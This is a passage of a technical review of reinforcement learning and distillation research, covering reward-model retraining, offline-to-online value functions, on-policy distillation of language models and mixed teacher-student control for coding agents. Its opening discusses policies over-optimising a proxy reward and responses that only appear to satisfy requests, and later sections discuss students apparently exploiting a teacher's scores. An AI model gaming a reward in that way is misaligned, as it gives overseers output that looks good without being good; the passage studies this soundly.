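Retraining the reward model did not repair a policy that an earlier reward model had already damaged. Wolf and colleagues continued training from the latest policy, as the formula of Gao and colleagues assumes, and used the equal-share sample as training data. The policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the original checkpoint with the same data strategy improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the difference to the continued policy's loss of variety, which left it little room to learn.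 Starting from weights between the old and new ones helped on average but could not fix the worst runs. Restarting was the most robust choice, though it discards the policy's progress each time.

Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds with every method tested. Even when the average proxy and gold scores were close, the distributions of the two scores diverged again as the policy moved further from its starting point. More rounds will not necessarily remove this gap, because a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the policy, which violates the condition for repeated retraining to converge.

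All these experiments also treat the gold model's labels as correct. Gao and colleagues point out that human labels can differ from what people want, for example when a response only appears to satisfy a request. Collecting more labels of the same kind on the policy's outputs would not correct that error.

### Value functions after offline pre-training

A *value function* estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a given state and then following the policy. In *offline pre-training*, a value function and a policy learn from a fixed set of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. In *online fine-tuning*, the policy then acts in the environment, and both the policy and the value function continue to learn, usually by *replay*, which is repeated training on stored transitions.

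Value functions are harder to repair than reward models because they supply part of their own labels. The label for a transition is the immediate reward plus γ times the value function's estimate for the next state and the action the policy would take there. If that estimate is too high, the error spreads to the estimates for earlier states. The correct value of an action also changes during training, since an action is worth more when better actions follow it. Old transitions remain useful because the training program can recompute their labels for the current policy.

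Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, use a small example to show how new data can at first make a good policy worse. In a version with numbers added, the best action in state A leads to a total reward of 10. Another action gives no immediate reward and leads to state B, which has a true value of 0. B is missing from the recorded data, and its estimated value is 50. The agent starts by taking the best action, then explores and reaches B. With γ = 0.9, the label for the bad action is 0.9 × 50 = 45, so the agent begins to prefer it. It recovers only after enough visits to B have lowered the estimate.

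In *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021), Lee, Seo and colleagues saw a similar drop with a simulated running robot. When they fine-tuned only on new transitions, the average return fell from about 4,500 to below 3,000. Sampling uniformly from the pooled old and new transitions prevented the early drop, but learning was slow and final performance suffered. If the recording contains a million transitions and the agent has collected 10,000, new data make up only about 1% of each training batch.

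Their remedy, *balanced replay*, trains a network to estimate each transition's density ratio, which is its frequency in the new data divided by its frequency in the recording. It then replays transitions in proportion to this ratio, which favours new data and the old data most like them, so the mixture adjusts automatically. Old transitions quickly dropped out of training when the recording came from random behaviour, but stayed in use throughout when it included expert behaviour.

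Lee and colleagues also found that the mixture alone was not enough. They combined it with an average of several *pessimistic* value functions, which pre-training had pushed towards low estimates for actions missing from the recording. In one test on partly expert data, the average return of a policy that started with an ordinary value function fell to zero at one point during fine-tuning. With broad random data, the two kinds of value function performed similarly.

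### When adding old and new data fails

Sometimes a pre-trained value function is so misleading that starting a new one works better. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, keep the old value function but add a second one. The pre-trained policy first acts for 25,000 steps without learning, and the new value function trains on the recorded data and these new transitions. When fine-tuning begins, the policy relies mostly on the old value function, then gradually shifts to the new one.

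The experiment compared four ways to prepare the new value function for a simulated four-legged robot that must cross a maze. The table gives normalised scores, out of 100, after 300,000 steps in the environment. "Play" and "diverse" are two recordings.

| Preparation of the new value function | Medium maze, play | Medium maze, diverse | Large maze, play | Large maze, diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
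| None | 92.4 | 92.8 | 1.0 | 33.8 |
| New data only | 95.6 | 95.4 | 0.0 | 54.0 |
| Old and new data, losses added | 96.6 | 97.2 | 0.0 | 15.2 |
| Old and new data, full method | 98.2 | 98.4 | 78.2 | 90.6 |

Adding the two losses worked well in the medium maze and failed in the large one. The full method uses the same two sources but a different objective:

L_old(ψ) + L_new(ψ − a∇L_old(ψ)),

where ψ stands for the value function's parameters and a is a small step size. The second term takes a trial step that reduces the error on old data, then measures the error on new data after that step. For small a, the objective is approximately the plain sum minus a times the dot product of the two gradients. It therefore favours parameters at which learning from the old data also helps with the new.

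Shin and colleagues blame the failure of the plain sum on a conflict between the two losses. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because preparing the value function on new data alone involves no such conflict and also scored 0.0 with the play recording. In the large maze, a badly prepared second value function was worse than none. When the policy ignored it completely, the scores were 46.0 and 52.0, far better than with the plain sum.

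Adding a well-prepared new value function could make a very large difference. On a simulated two-legged walker with recorded data from random behaviour, the full method scored 88.1, while fine-tuning the old value function with the same objective, without adding a new one, scored 9.3. In this case the recorded data were still useful, but the value function trained on them was hard to repair.

### Avoiding a drop in performance

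The final score doesn't show how a policy performed during fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues give the example of a hospital heating system, whose operator can't accept weeks of discomfort in return for lower energy use later. They fine-tuned near-optimal policies in two environments with several methods meant to limit any drop in performance, including keeping a frozen copy of the old policy, penalising changes to the policy and averaging pessimistic value functions. With every method, performance still dropped in at least one environment.

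They then tested SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm without such protection, on three simulated robots. On two, performance fell almost to the level of random actions before recovering, regardless of the quality of the recorded data. On the third, performance fell further when the initial policy was better. SAC eventually did better with pre-training than without it. Methods designed for recorded data, which avoid unfamiliar actions, largely prevented the drop but often learned slowly.

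Wang and colleagues get a better compromise by changing the roll-in policy. Their algorithm extends Jump Start, in which the pre-trained policy acts for the first part of each run and the learner takes over near the end. A mistake near the end affects only a few steps, while an early one can lead the rest of the run into unfamiliar states. The learner's share of the run grows as its performance improves. Jump Start uses a threshold to decide when to increase that share, and the best threshold varied between tasks. Wang and colleagues' algorithm instead decides by estimating the value of the combined policy from old and new data. It also keeps updating the pre-trained policy with a cautious method.

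Across nine combinations of robot and recording, the algorithm improved about as much as SAC, with only slightly larger drops than the most cautious method. Drops are measured by the worst return during fine-tuning, so one unlucky run can strongly affect the result. The learner's share of the steps also adjusted sensibly in the examples examined. For one robot, it grew quickly when the pre-trained policy was mediocre and stayed below 100 of the 1,000 steps when that policy was near-optimal.

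### A correct reward function in an inaccurate simulator

A reward predictor can fail even if it is accurate on every real state, because a planner also needs rewards for the impossible states that its dynamics model produces. In Talvitie's spaceship game, firing loses the player 1 point, a bullseye earns 20 and any other hit earns 10. An explosion on the screen shows which reward the player received. In one variant, the dynamics model predicts each pixel from an area too small to include the bullet below a target, so it draws the explosion wrongly. A reward function written from the game's rules gives points only for a correctly drawn explosion, so it gives none for the predicted hit, and the planner is left with only the penalty for firing.

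Malformed explosions never appear in the real game, so more real data can't teach the reward predictor how to score them. Talvitie therefore extends hallucinated replay from the dynamics model to the reward predictor, which learns to give each imagined screen the real reward from the same step. For example, it learns to give a malformed explosion 20 points if the shot hit the bullseye in the real game.

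This also gives a tighter bound on planning error. For a deterministic game and simulated actions that ignore the state, as before, the average error in the predicted value of a T-step rollout is at most

Σ γᵗ⁻¹ E|real reward at step t − predicted reward for the imagined state at step t|, summed over t = 1 to T.

The bound has no separate term for errors in the imagined states. A usual bound counts every wrong state as if its reward were also completely wrong, whereas here a distorted screen adds nothing to the bound if its predicted reward is right.

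Talvitie tested this with one dynamics model trained only on real transitions and another trained with hallucinated replay. In the variant with malformed explosions, the model trained with hallucinated replay still failed with the hand-written reward function and did poorly with a reward predictor trained on real screens. With a reward predictor trained on imagined screens, it performed about as well as planning with a perfect model. When the bullseyes moved, training the reward predictor on imagined screens again gave the best results with either dynamics model.

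The repaired reward predictor is specific to one flawed dynamics model. If that model changes, the same distorted screen may correspond to a different real state, so Talvitie's algorithm retrains both the predictor and the model in every round. The method would also be harder to use if rewards were rare, because few of the imagined states would have an informative label.

### How much old data to keep

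The evidence supports keeping all earlier comparisons when training reward models. A preference between two responses remains valid when the policy changes, and the old comparisons cover responses that the policy will produce again if it restarts from its original checkpoint. The main drawback is that training takes longer with each round. Wolf and colleagues did not vary the share of new data independently of the number of rounds, so their results do not show which share is best for a fixed labelling budget.

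The evidence on value functions is less consistent. In experiments by Shin and colleagues, RLPD, which takes half of each batch from recorded data and half from new data, reached a total score of 866 over nine locomotion tasks without offline pre-training. Pre-training raised this to 888, and adding the second value function raised it to 919. The half-and-half mixture that Ross and Bagnell proposed for dynamics models is therefore a strong default for value functions too, although these experiments did not compare it with other proportions.

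Fine-tuning can also work with less old data. When Shin and colleagues replayed only new transitions during fine-tuning, their full method's total on the same nine tasks fell only from 934 to 901. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Luo and colleagues in which another method learned faster without the recorded data. These results are consistent with the sharp early drop that Lee and colleagues saw. A policy's performance can fall and recover long before its final score is measured, and the second value function had already trained on both sources before fine-tuning began.

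The old data are most useful at the start, when the value function's estimates for new states are least reliable. Their share should then fall as the policy moves away from them, but more slowly if they contain behaviour that a good policy would repeat. Balanced replay adjusts the share this way automatically. But the failure in the large maze shows that training on both old and new data can still produce a bad value function, so engineers also need to check it before it guides the policy.

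## Experiments on language models distilled on their own outputs

A reward model gives a whole response one score, whereas a stronger language model can score every token, which gives the model in training much more information per response. *Distillation* trains a weaker student model to reproduce the next-token probabilities of a stronger teacher. The student usually trains on text the teacher wrote (off-policy), but once deployed, it has to continue text it wrote itself.

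*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) defines the resulting exposure bias as the student's average divergence from the teacher on text the student wrote, minus its average divergence on text the teacher wrote. If the divergence is 0.25 per token on the student's text and 0.10 on the teacher's, the exposure bias is 0.15.

*On-policy distillation* trains the student on its own text. The student writes a response, the teacher computes a probability for each token given everything before it, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The method resembles DAgger with the teacher as the expert, except that it normally discards each batch of responses after using it. Unlike scheduled sampling, it gives the student targets that fit what the student wrote.

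### The loss on each token

Let s be the text so far, p(v|s) the teacher's probability that the next token is v, and q(v|s) the student's. Off-policy distillation usually minimises the *forward* KL divergence, summed over the positions of a response by the teacher:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v|s) log[p(v|s)/q(v|s)].

On-policy distillation usually minimises the *reverse* divergence, summed over the positions of a response by the student:

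KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v|s) log[q(v|s)/p(v|s)].

Suppose the next word can only be "so", "thus" or "but". The teacher splits nearly all its probability between the first two. One student nearly always writes "so", and another spreads its probability over all three.

| | "so" | "thus" | "but" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49% | 49% | 2% | | |
| Narrow student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.58 | 0.63 |
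| Spread-out student | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.42 | 0.90 |

Forward KL is higher for the narrow student because it almost never writes "thus", while reverse KL is higher for the spread-out student because it often writes "but". A student trained with reverse KL can therefore learn one of the teacher's options and leave out the others.

Many implementations use only the token the student sampled instead of computing the whole sum, and take log p − log q as that token's *advantage*. A positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. When the spread-out student samples "but", the advantage is log(0.02/0.4), or about −3.0. For the narrow student, "thus" has an advantage of +3.9, but the student rarely gets that signal because it samples "thus" only once in a hundred visits.

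The method goes back to two 2024 conference papers, Agarwal and colleagues' *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* and Gu and colleagues' *MiniLLM*. Much of the later work follows the recipe in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025. The recipe replaces the reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning program with the advantage above. Each token's update depends only on that token's advantage, not on its effect on later text. The teacher processes each response in a single pass, which takes much less compute than generating one.

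### Evidence that it helps

Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on another model's responses to 400,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model solved 60% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, covering some 77,000 prompts, raised this to 70%. The company estimates that further fine-tuning on teacher text would need 9 to 30 times as much computation to reach 70%, depending on whether the computation used to generate the text is included. This estimate extrapolates a trend to 2 million prompts, and the company did not train a model on that many.

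The Qwen team's own technical report gives a measured comparison of on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, rather than with training on more teacher text. Both started from a score of 55.0% on the same competition. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

The low-bit models of Chen and colleagues provide a more direct test. Retraining on fixed texts had left these models prone to loops. In a second stage, they were trained on their own responses. A full-precision teacher graded the tokens, and training also rewarded correct final answers and code that passed its tests. Averaged over four models and two precisions, the share of full-precision performance that the low-bit models kept rose from 35% to 70% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 66% to 91% on the coding test HumanEval. For the smallest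 Qwen3 model at the higher precision, the share of MATH-500 answers ending in repeated phrases fell from 70% to 17%, close to the full-precision model's rate.

The control trained the same models for the same number of extra steps on answers the teacher had written. On-policy distillation did better in all 16 comparisons, across two model sizes, two precisions and four benchmarks. In one comparison, it scored 45.6% on MATH-500, against 23.2% for the control. Doubling or tripling the control's mathematics training barely improved its results.

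The comparison still favours the on-policy method in two ways. Only that method received rewards for correct answers, so some of the gain may come from reinforcement learning. Both methods also used the same learning rate, about a seventh of the rate in the earlier fixed-text stage, and this may have been too low for the control.

### When the teacher's text is enough

The learning rate matters a great deal. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to make several experts from one starting model, then trained a fresh copy of that model to combine their skills. They chose the learning rate separately for each method. The best rates for off-policy training were about five times those for on-policy training, and changing only the rate moved the validation score of ordinary fine-tuning by up to 11.3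 points.

Keeping only the teacher responses that succeeded let fine-tuning recover 6.5 to 7 percentage points more of the experts' improvement, but it added at most 1.6 points for training on the student's own responses.

With these changes, the advantage of on-policy distillation on the experts' own tasks disappeared. The study compared two off-policy methods, full on-policy distillation and a hybrid on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, the best and worst methods differed by at most 3.5 percentage points of recovery when the experts covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries, and by at most 4.6 points when they covered three agent tasks. For the largest model, on-policy distillation used 14.8 and 23.1 times as many GPU-hours as fine-tuning, excluding the one-time computation needed to generate the teacher's text.

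Xie and colleagues then reran four published comparisons. The table shows on-policy distillation's lead in points, first as published and then against fine-tuning with a tuned learning rate and filtered responses.

| Method in the original study | Task | Published lead | Lead in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | Mathematics, code and instructions | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SKD | School mathematics | 6.6 | 2.8 |
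| TCOD | Household tasks in a text environment | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| ReOPD | Mathematics with a Python tool | 6.0 | 0.1 |

Most of the 34-point lead disappeared before any tuning, because the rebuilt fine-tuning baseline scored 65.7% instead of the published 28.8%. Filtering did not always help, and it slightly lowered the score on school mathematics, perhaps because it removed every prompt the teacher had failed. Three of the four reruns used the same benchmarks to choose settings and to report results, which can inflate scores.

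Why can teacher text be enough when the student will have to continue its own? Xie and colleagues give an argument close to the one for horizon-free behaviour cloning. Add up the forward KL over all the tokens of a teacher response and call the expected total L. By the chain rule for KL divergence, L equals the divergence between the teacher's and the student's distributions over whole responses. A standard inequality then gives

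|teacher's success rate − student's success rate| ≤ √(L/2).

If L is 0.02, the success rates differ by at most 10 percentage points, no matter how the student's errors affect its later text. The bound depends on the response's length only through L, the total loss over all tokens. For a 1,000-token response, L = 0.02 means an average loss of 0.00002 per token. If the average is 0.001, L is 1 and the bound is 71 points, which is nearly useless.

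The same inequality holds for the reverse KL summed over the student's responses, so this bound doesn't favour either method. The outcome depends on whether training can make the total small. In this study it could, at least for one expert at a time, because the student had the same architecture as every expert and could in principle copy any one of them exactly. One student may not be able to match all the experts at once. Filtering also changes the target, because fine-tuning then imitates only the teacher's successful responses. With filtered responses, the bound also no longer directly covers off-policy training on the teacher's full probabilities.

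The methods' results diverged when the experts had 8 billion parameters and the student had 1.7 billion. On the agent tasks, fine-tuning recovered 99.3% of the experts' gains and on-policy distillation recovered 73.3%. But on tasks outside the experts' training, the student's score fell by 14.8 points with fine-tuning and only 3.3 with on-policy distillation. The pattern was the same on the mixed set of tasks, where fine-tuning recovered 92.5% of the gains and lost 9.2 points, while on-policy distillation recovered 77.4% and lost 2.3. A likely reason is that on-policy updates mostly change the probabilities of outputs the student already produces, while training on teacher text moves it towards unfamiliar behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is useful.

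### Reducing exposure bias without student text

Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues reduce exposure bias while training only on the teacher's text, by mixing *soft labels* (the teacher's full distribution over the next token) with *hard labels* (the single token the teacher wrote). For a student with 3 billion parameters and a teacher with 7 billion, the average score on four reasoning benchmarks was 51.9 with soft labels alone, 52.5 with hard labels alone, 53.6 with a fixed mixture and 55.2 with the best adaptive mixture.

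Adding hard labels made the student match the teacher less closely on the teacher's text. The scores still rose because exposure bias fell by more than this match worsened.

Their explanation divides a response into *bridges*, where the next token must be exact, and *gardens*, where several tokens would be acceptable. Replacing a plus sign with a minus ruins a derivation, but replacing "excellent" with "great" rarely matters. They define the difference by forcing one token at one point, letting the teacher write everything else, and measuring how much the student's average loss rises. Their bound on exposure bias weights each difference between student and teacher by this rise. Hard labels concentrate the student's probability on the teacher's choice, which helps on bridges, while soft labels preserve the variety that is acceptable in gardens.

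With unlimited data and a flexible enough student, hard labels and forward KL lead to the same solution, so the benefit depends on limited data or capacity. The fixed mixture beat on-policy distillation by 1.43% on average, with about a tenth of the training compute. That comparison used the same settings for both methods, which may have put one at a disadvantage because the best learning rates differ so much. Two of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, where a student has little room to drift. Applying the mixture to text the student had written also improved on-policy training.

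### How agreement can hide a failure

Thinking Machines Lab called reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means behaviour to which the teacher gives high probability. One of the company's examples shows a weakness in this argument. A student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and gets it wrong. The teacher gives low probability to the phrases where the reasoning goes wrong, but not to the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the text before it.

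Repetition is an extreme case. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 1.7-billion-parameter one that had only been pre-trained. On a fixed set of mathematics prompts, the share of responses with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% before distillation to 48.4% after, and one response contained "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

To test how repetition changed the teacher's predictions, the researchers built texts with different numbers of copies of the repeated phrases. After sixteen copies, the divergence between student and teacher was 63 times smaller, and the teacher had become more certain of its own predictions. When the teacher continued loops that the student had actually produced, it kept repeating in 93% of cases. In a response that repeated "You are a helpful assistant", the median divergence was 0.0004, so by this measure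 the student was imitating the teacher almost perfectly. Yet after training, the student solved an average of 6.9% of problems across nine benchmarks, the same as before. Its responses averaged 22,395 tokens, and 65.5% had no final answer in the required format.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, traced such a collapse in the same two models to the token that ends a response. The student and teacher use different end tokens, so when the student ends an answer, the teacher gives the student's token almost no probability, and the token's advantage is very negative. In a batch with the same student and a different teacher, the advantage was −22.5, meaning the teacher gave the token a probability about six billion times lower than the student did.

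Training therefore suppresses the student's end token, but the teacher's end token does not replace it, because the student almost never writes that token. Zhang and colleagues show that one update changes the probability q of the written token roughly in proportion to

|advantage| × q(1 − q)².

If the teacher is almost certain that the next token should be the end token, but the student gives that token a probability of one in a million, the student will write it only about once in every million times it reaches that point. Even when it does, the update barely raises the token's probability. An update on a token with a probability of 30% and an advantage of −3 changes that token's probability tens of thousands of times as much.

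Without a usable way to stop, the student keeps generating text and eventually repeats itself. Given the repeated text, the teacher predicts more of it. Both models give the next token nearly the same probability, so the advantage is close to zero and training barely corrects the student.

The mismatch also disturbs learning at other positions, because all positions share the same network. Among 200 positions in the sampled batch, the end token accounted for 32% of the influence that positions had on one another's updates. When an update included only one position, the probability of the token at that position nearly always moved in the direction of its advantage, but in ordinary training this happened only about half the time.

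Aligning the two end tokens, or ignoring the updates at those tokens, removed the collapse, which is good evidence that the mismatch caused it. Zhang and colleagues add that a mismatch does such damage only when the teacher puts nearly all its probability on a token that the response needs but the student cannot produce.

Each token's update ignores later text, so the low divergence inside a loop cannot reward the token that started it. Yu and colleagues' description of the loops as the student exploiting the teacher is therefore not literally accurate. The loops persist because nothing in training discourages them. The paper's two examples also suggest that the student fails to stop, since "I hope it is correct" is a common last line in worked mathematics answers and "You are a helpful assistant" usually opens a new conversation.

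### Repairs that restore the teacher's missing tokens

Besides fixing the end token, engineers can fine-tune the student on good responses before on-policy distillation starts. The student then generates the teacher's preferred tokens often enough to be trained on them.

Yu and colleagues instead change the loss, with a method called TIDE. It trains only on the positions with the worst mismatches, and treats the two directions of mismatch differently. If the student gives its token far more probability than the teacher does, TIDE replaces the advantage a with

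2(e^(a/2) − 1).

This leaves small values nearly unchanged, turning −0.1 into −0.098, but the result never falls below −2. The limit matters because the most negative 1% of tokens had supplied almost half of the total gradient. If the student gives low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, TIDE directly raises the student's probability for the teacher's sixteen most likely tokens, whether or not the student sampled them. The student had given these low-probability tokens a median probability of about 0.0002, so it would take thousands of attempts to sample one.

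For the badly matched pair, TIDE raised average accuracy from 6.9% to 20.3% and cut the average response to 7,294 tokens. The teacher scored 36.6%. Each half of the method alone reached more than 18%, but with much longer responses. For a well-matched pair, in which the teacher was the student after further reinforcement learning, standard on-policy distillation raised accuracy from 37.1% to 45.7%, and TIDE added only one more percentage point.

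In a related experiment, training only on the 60% of positions where the badly matched models agreed best left accuracy at 7.2%. Training on the 20% where they disagreed most raised it to 14.6%, though the responses became even longer. High agreement is therefore a poor guide to which tokens are worth training on.

Zhang and colleagues switch from reverse to forward KL at positions where the student gives less than 20% of its probability to the set of tokens that make up the top 90% of the teacher's probability, or where it underestimates much of that set by more than a factor of six. Across three student sizes, the switch improved average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points in mathematics and by 2.9 to 3.4 points in code. Each training step took at most 6.8% longer. Using forward KL at every position did not work better.

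Both methods still train on the student's own text and get their gains by changing the target at each token. The failure therefore comes at least partly from estimating reverse KL with a single sampled token.

### When the teacher reads flawed reasoning

A teacher's predictions could also be poor training targets on student text that does not repeat. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call this *reversed exposure bias*, because the teacher has to continue text it would not have generated. They report that the teacher gives the student's tokens lower probability than the student does, and that the gap between the teacher's predictions on student text and on its own text widens as responses get longer.

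This evidence is weaker than it looks. On text the student wrote, the student's average log-probability cannot be lower than the teacher's, because reverse KL is never negative, so even a perfect teacher would show this gap whenever the two models differ. A teacher should also predict different tokens after different texts. The loops are clearer evidence, because in them the teacher goes on to write plainly bad text.

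The proposed remedy, MOTAB, lets the student reason step by step while the teacher scores each step by its average probability. The minimum acceptable score is lower where the teacher is uncertain, since several steps may then be reasonable. If a step falls below the minimum, MOTAB looks back for the steepest drop in score, returns to the point just before it, and has the teacher write the rest. The training example keeps the student's flawed steps, adds a word such as "However", and then gives the teacher's correction. This trains the student to recover from its own mistakes without requiring the teacher to continue from them.

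A 4-billion-parameter student trained using MOTAB with a 32-billion-parameter teacher solved 34.2% of AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt, compared with 21.3% when fine-tuned on the teacher's responses. Without MOTAB's return to an earlier point, the student solved 30.8%, which supports the idea that the teacher's corrections are better when they start from sound text.

But in a separate test with smaller models, MOTAB did about as well as the on-policy method it was meant to improve on. On the same competition, MOTAB scored 33.8% and a version of on-policy distillation that uses several teacher tokens per position scored 32.9%, a difference of two answers out of 240. Fine-tuning scored 18.8%. On MATH-500, MOTAB scored 79.0% and the on-policy method scored 79.2%. In this test, any harm from the teacher's unreliability did not outweigh the benefit of training on the student's text.

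### Why the results conflict

One difference is how close the student is to the teacher at the start. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) names two conditions for success: the student and teacher have compatible patterns of reasoning, and the teacher has abilities the student has not already met in training. Yu and colleagues' well-matched pair seems to satisfy both, and their badly matched pair probably fails the first.

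Even when Zhang and colleagues started from fine-tuned models, larger students gained more from standard on-policy distillation. Average accuracy rose by 0.8 points for the smallest student, 3.8 for the middle one and 5.1 for the largest. But for the two smaller students, the estimated chance that at least one of eight answers was correct fell by 3 to 4 points. Studies that score only single answers may therefore miss this kind of loss.

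Implementation may matter as much as the choice of method. Yu et al. and Zhang et al. each used standard on-policy distillation to train the same 1.7-billion-parameter student from the same 8-billion-parameter teacher, with mathematics prompts from the same source. On the AMC 2023 competition, Yu et al.'s student scored 10.3% and Zhang et al.'s scored 38.4%, although the teacher scored about 69% in both papers. Zhang et al.'s student, trained without TIDE, nearly matched the 39.4% that Yu et al. achieved with it. Different handling of end tokens or a different choice of checkpoint could produce such a gap, and either would change how much a new loss appears to help.

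The student's capacity can't fully explain the results. A model with less than three bits per weight cannot copy its full-precision teacher exactly, and theory suggests that such errors can do more damage over long responses. This fits the large on-policy gains that Chen and colleagues found on long answers. But a 1.7-billion-parameter student cannot copy an 8-billion-parameter expert exactly either, and fine-tuning recovered more of the expert's skill in that case. That student learned from filtered responses at a learning rate chosen for the purpose, while the compressed models' control had neither advantage.

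Another difference is that the compressed models were trained with rewards for correct answers as well as the teacher's probabilities, while the badly matched student had only the probabilities. This may explain why on-policy distillation reduced loops in the compressed models and increased them in the badly matched student. A response that repeats itself until it reaches the length limit earns no reward, however closely its tokens agree with the teacher's.

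## Experiments on language-model agents trained under mixed teacher and student control

When a language model writes a single answer, its mistakes change only the text it reads next. An agent that uses tools over many turns also changes its environment. A coding agent, for example, searches a repository, edits files and runs tests, and the result of each action becomes part of its next input. If it breaks a file at turn 5, later tests run on the broken code.

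### The cold-start problem

Long tasks also make it hard for a weak student to learn from its own runs, because it may rarely get close to finishing. Suppose a student makes a useful move 90% of the time, and one bad move ruins the run. After 30 turns, only about 4% of its runs are still on track, or 22 out of 512. If a teacher that never errs takes a random 60% of the turns, the share rises to 29%, or about 150 runs.

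*TCOD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme failure of on-policy distillation in three simulated environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and science experiments (ScienceWorld). The student, with 1.7 billion parameters, succeeded in fewer than 0.4% of tasks in each, while its 30-billion-parameter teacher succeeded in 18% to 40%. On-policy distillation does not always fail this badly. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used it with a student and teacher of the same sizes from the same model family, and the student solved 24% of household tasks in familiar settings and 27% in new ones.

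In both studies, the teacher assigned lower probability to the student's tokens as the number of turns increased. Both papers infer that the teacher's guidance becomes less reliable, but the drop alone does not prove this, just as it does not for long single answers.

### Sharing control by coin toss or by handover

Letting the teacher take some turns is meant to solve the cold-start problem while still showing the student its own mistakes. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on software repair in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. Their students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion. They trained the students on 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software issues with tests that check the repair.

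The experiments compared two ways of sharing control between teacher and student. In the "DAgger-style" scheme, one of the two is chosen at random to act at each turn. The probability of choosing the teacher is 100% in the first round of training, 80% in the second and 60% in each of the remaining three. In the "AggreVaTe-style" scheme, the student acts first, for up to 40 turns, and the teacher then finishes the task. The student's part tends to get longer as training proceeds.

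Under both schemes, the teacher writes an action at every turn, even when the student's action is carried out, and the student trains to reproduce the teacher's. The second scheme uses AggreVaTe's handover but not its cost-to-go labels. Because the student learns from written actions, the teacher can be a commercial model whose token probabilities are unavailable. Ordinary on-policy distillation needs those probabilities. Each round collects runs on 512 tasks, discards runs that end without a valid patch (a proposed code change) and makes three training passes over the rest. As the paper describes it, each round trains only on its own batch, whereas DAgger would also train on earlier batches.

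The coin-toss scheme never gives the student full control. Even in the last rounds, the student takes only 1.7 turns in a row on average, and the chance that it takes any given ten consecutive turns is about 1 in 10,000. DAgger's guarantee requires the teacher's average share of turns to tend to zero, so it does not cover this schedule.

The table shows the percentage of tasks each student resolved on SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of real software issues, and on 100 SWE-Gym tasks held out from training.

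| Training method | 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 8B, SWE-bench Verified | 4B, held-out tasks | 8B, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 | 5 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 8.2 | 8 | 4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9 | 23.4 | 15 | 12 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 | 16 | 16 |
| Coin toss at each turn | 27.3 | 29.8 | 17 | 19 |
| Student first, then teacher | 24.5 | 27.3 | 16 | 17 |

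The SWE-bench scores cover 466 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, because 34 from one software library would not build. The coin toss therefore beat on-policy distillation by 18 tasks with the smaller student and 17 with the larger one. The handover scheme's lead was five tasks with each student. If the results of two methods were independent, the standard error of their difference would be nearly 3 percentage points, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs. The coin toss's lead is more credible because it appears with both students, but the handover scheme's lead could easily be due to chance.

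The reinforcement learning score is weak evidence of what that method can achieve, because the model trained on only 293 tasks. The algorithm compares eight attempts at the same task and gets no training signal when all eight succeed or all fail, so this set leans toward tasks of moderate difficulty. Supervised fine-tuning also had less data than the mixed schemes. It used only the 684 teacher runs that passed the tests, while the mixed schemes collected 2,560 runs and kept every one with a valid patch, whether or not the patch was correct.

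On-policy distillation is the closest comparison to the coin-toss method, with the same number of rounds, batch size and learning rate. However, in on-policy distillation the student takes every turn, and the teacher grades the student's tokens instead of writing its own action. A run in which the student took every turn and the teacher wrote the labels would have separated these two effects. Without that run, the smaller student's gain of 3.9 points could come from the mixing, the labels or both.

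### Early progress, divergence and failures

If mixing solves the cold-start problem, it should help most early in training. After about 3,000 effective training samples, the 4-billion-parameter student resolved 20% of a 100-task subset of SWE-bench Verified under either mixed scheme, compared with 13% under on-policy distillation. With more training, the coin-toss scheme reached 26%, while supervised fine-tuning peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%.

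The coin-toss scheme may lead early simply because the teacher takes every turn in its first round, which makes that round ordinary imitation of the teacher. Fine-tuning the student on teacher runs first might give on-policy distillation the same start. The filter probably widened the gap too, because the untrained student submitted a patch for only 52% of SWE-bench tasks, so on-policy distillation may have lost around half of its first batch.

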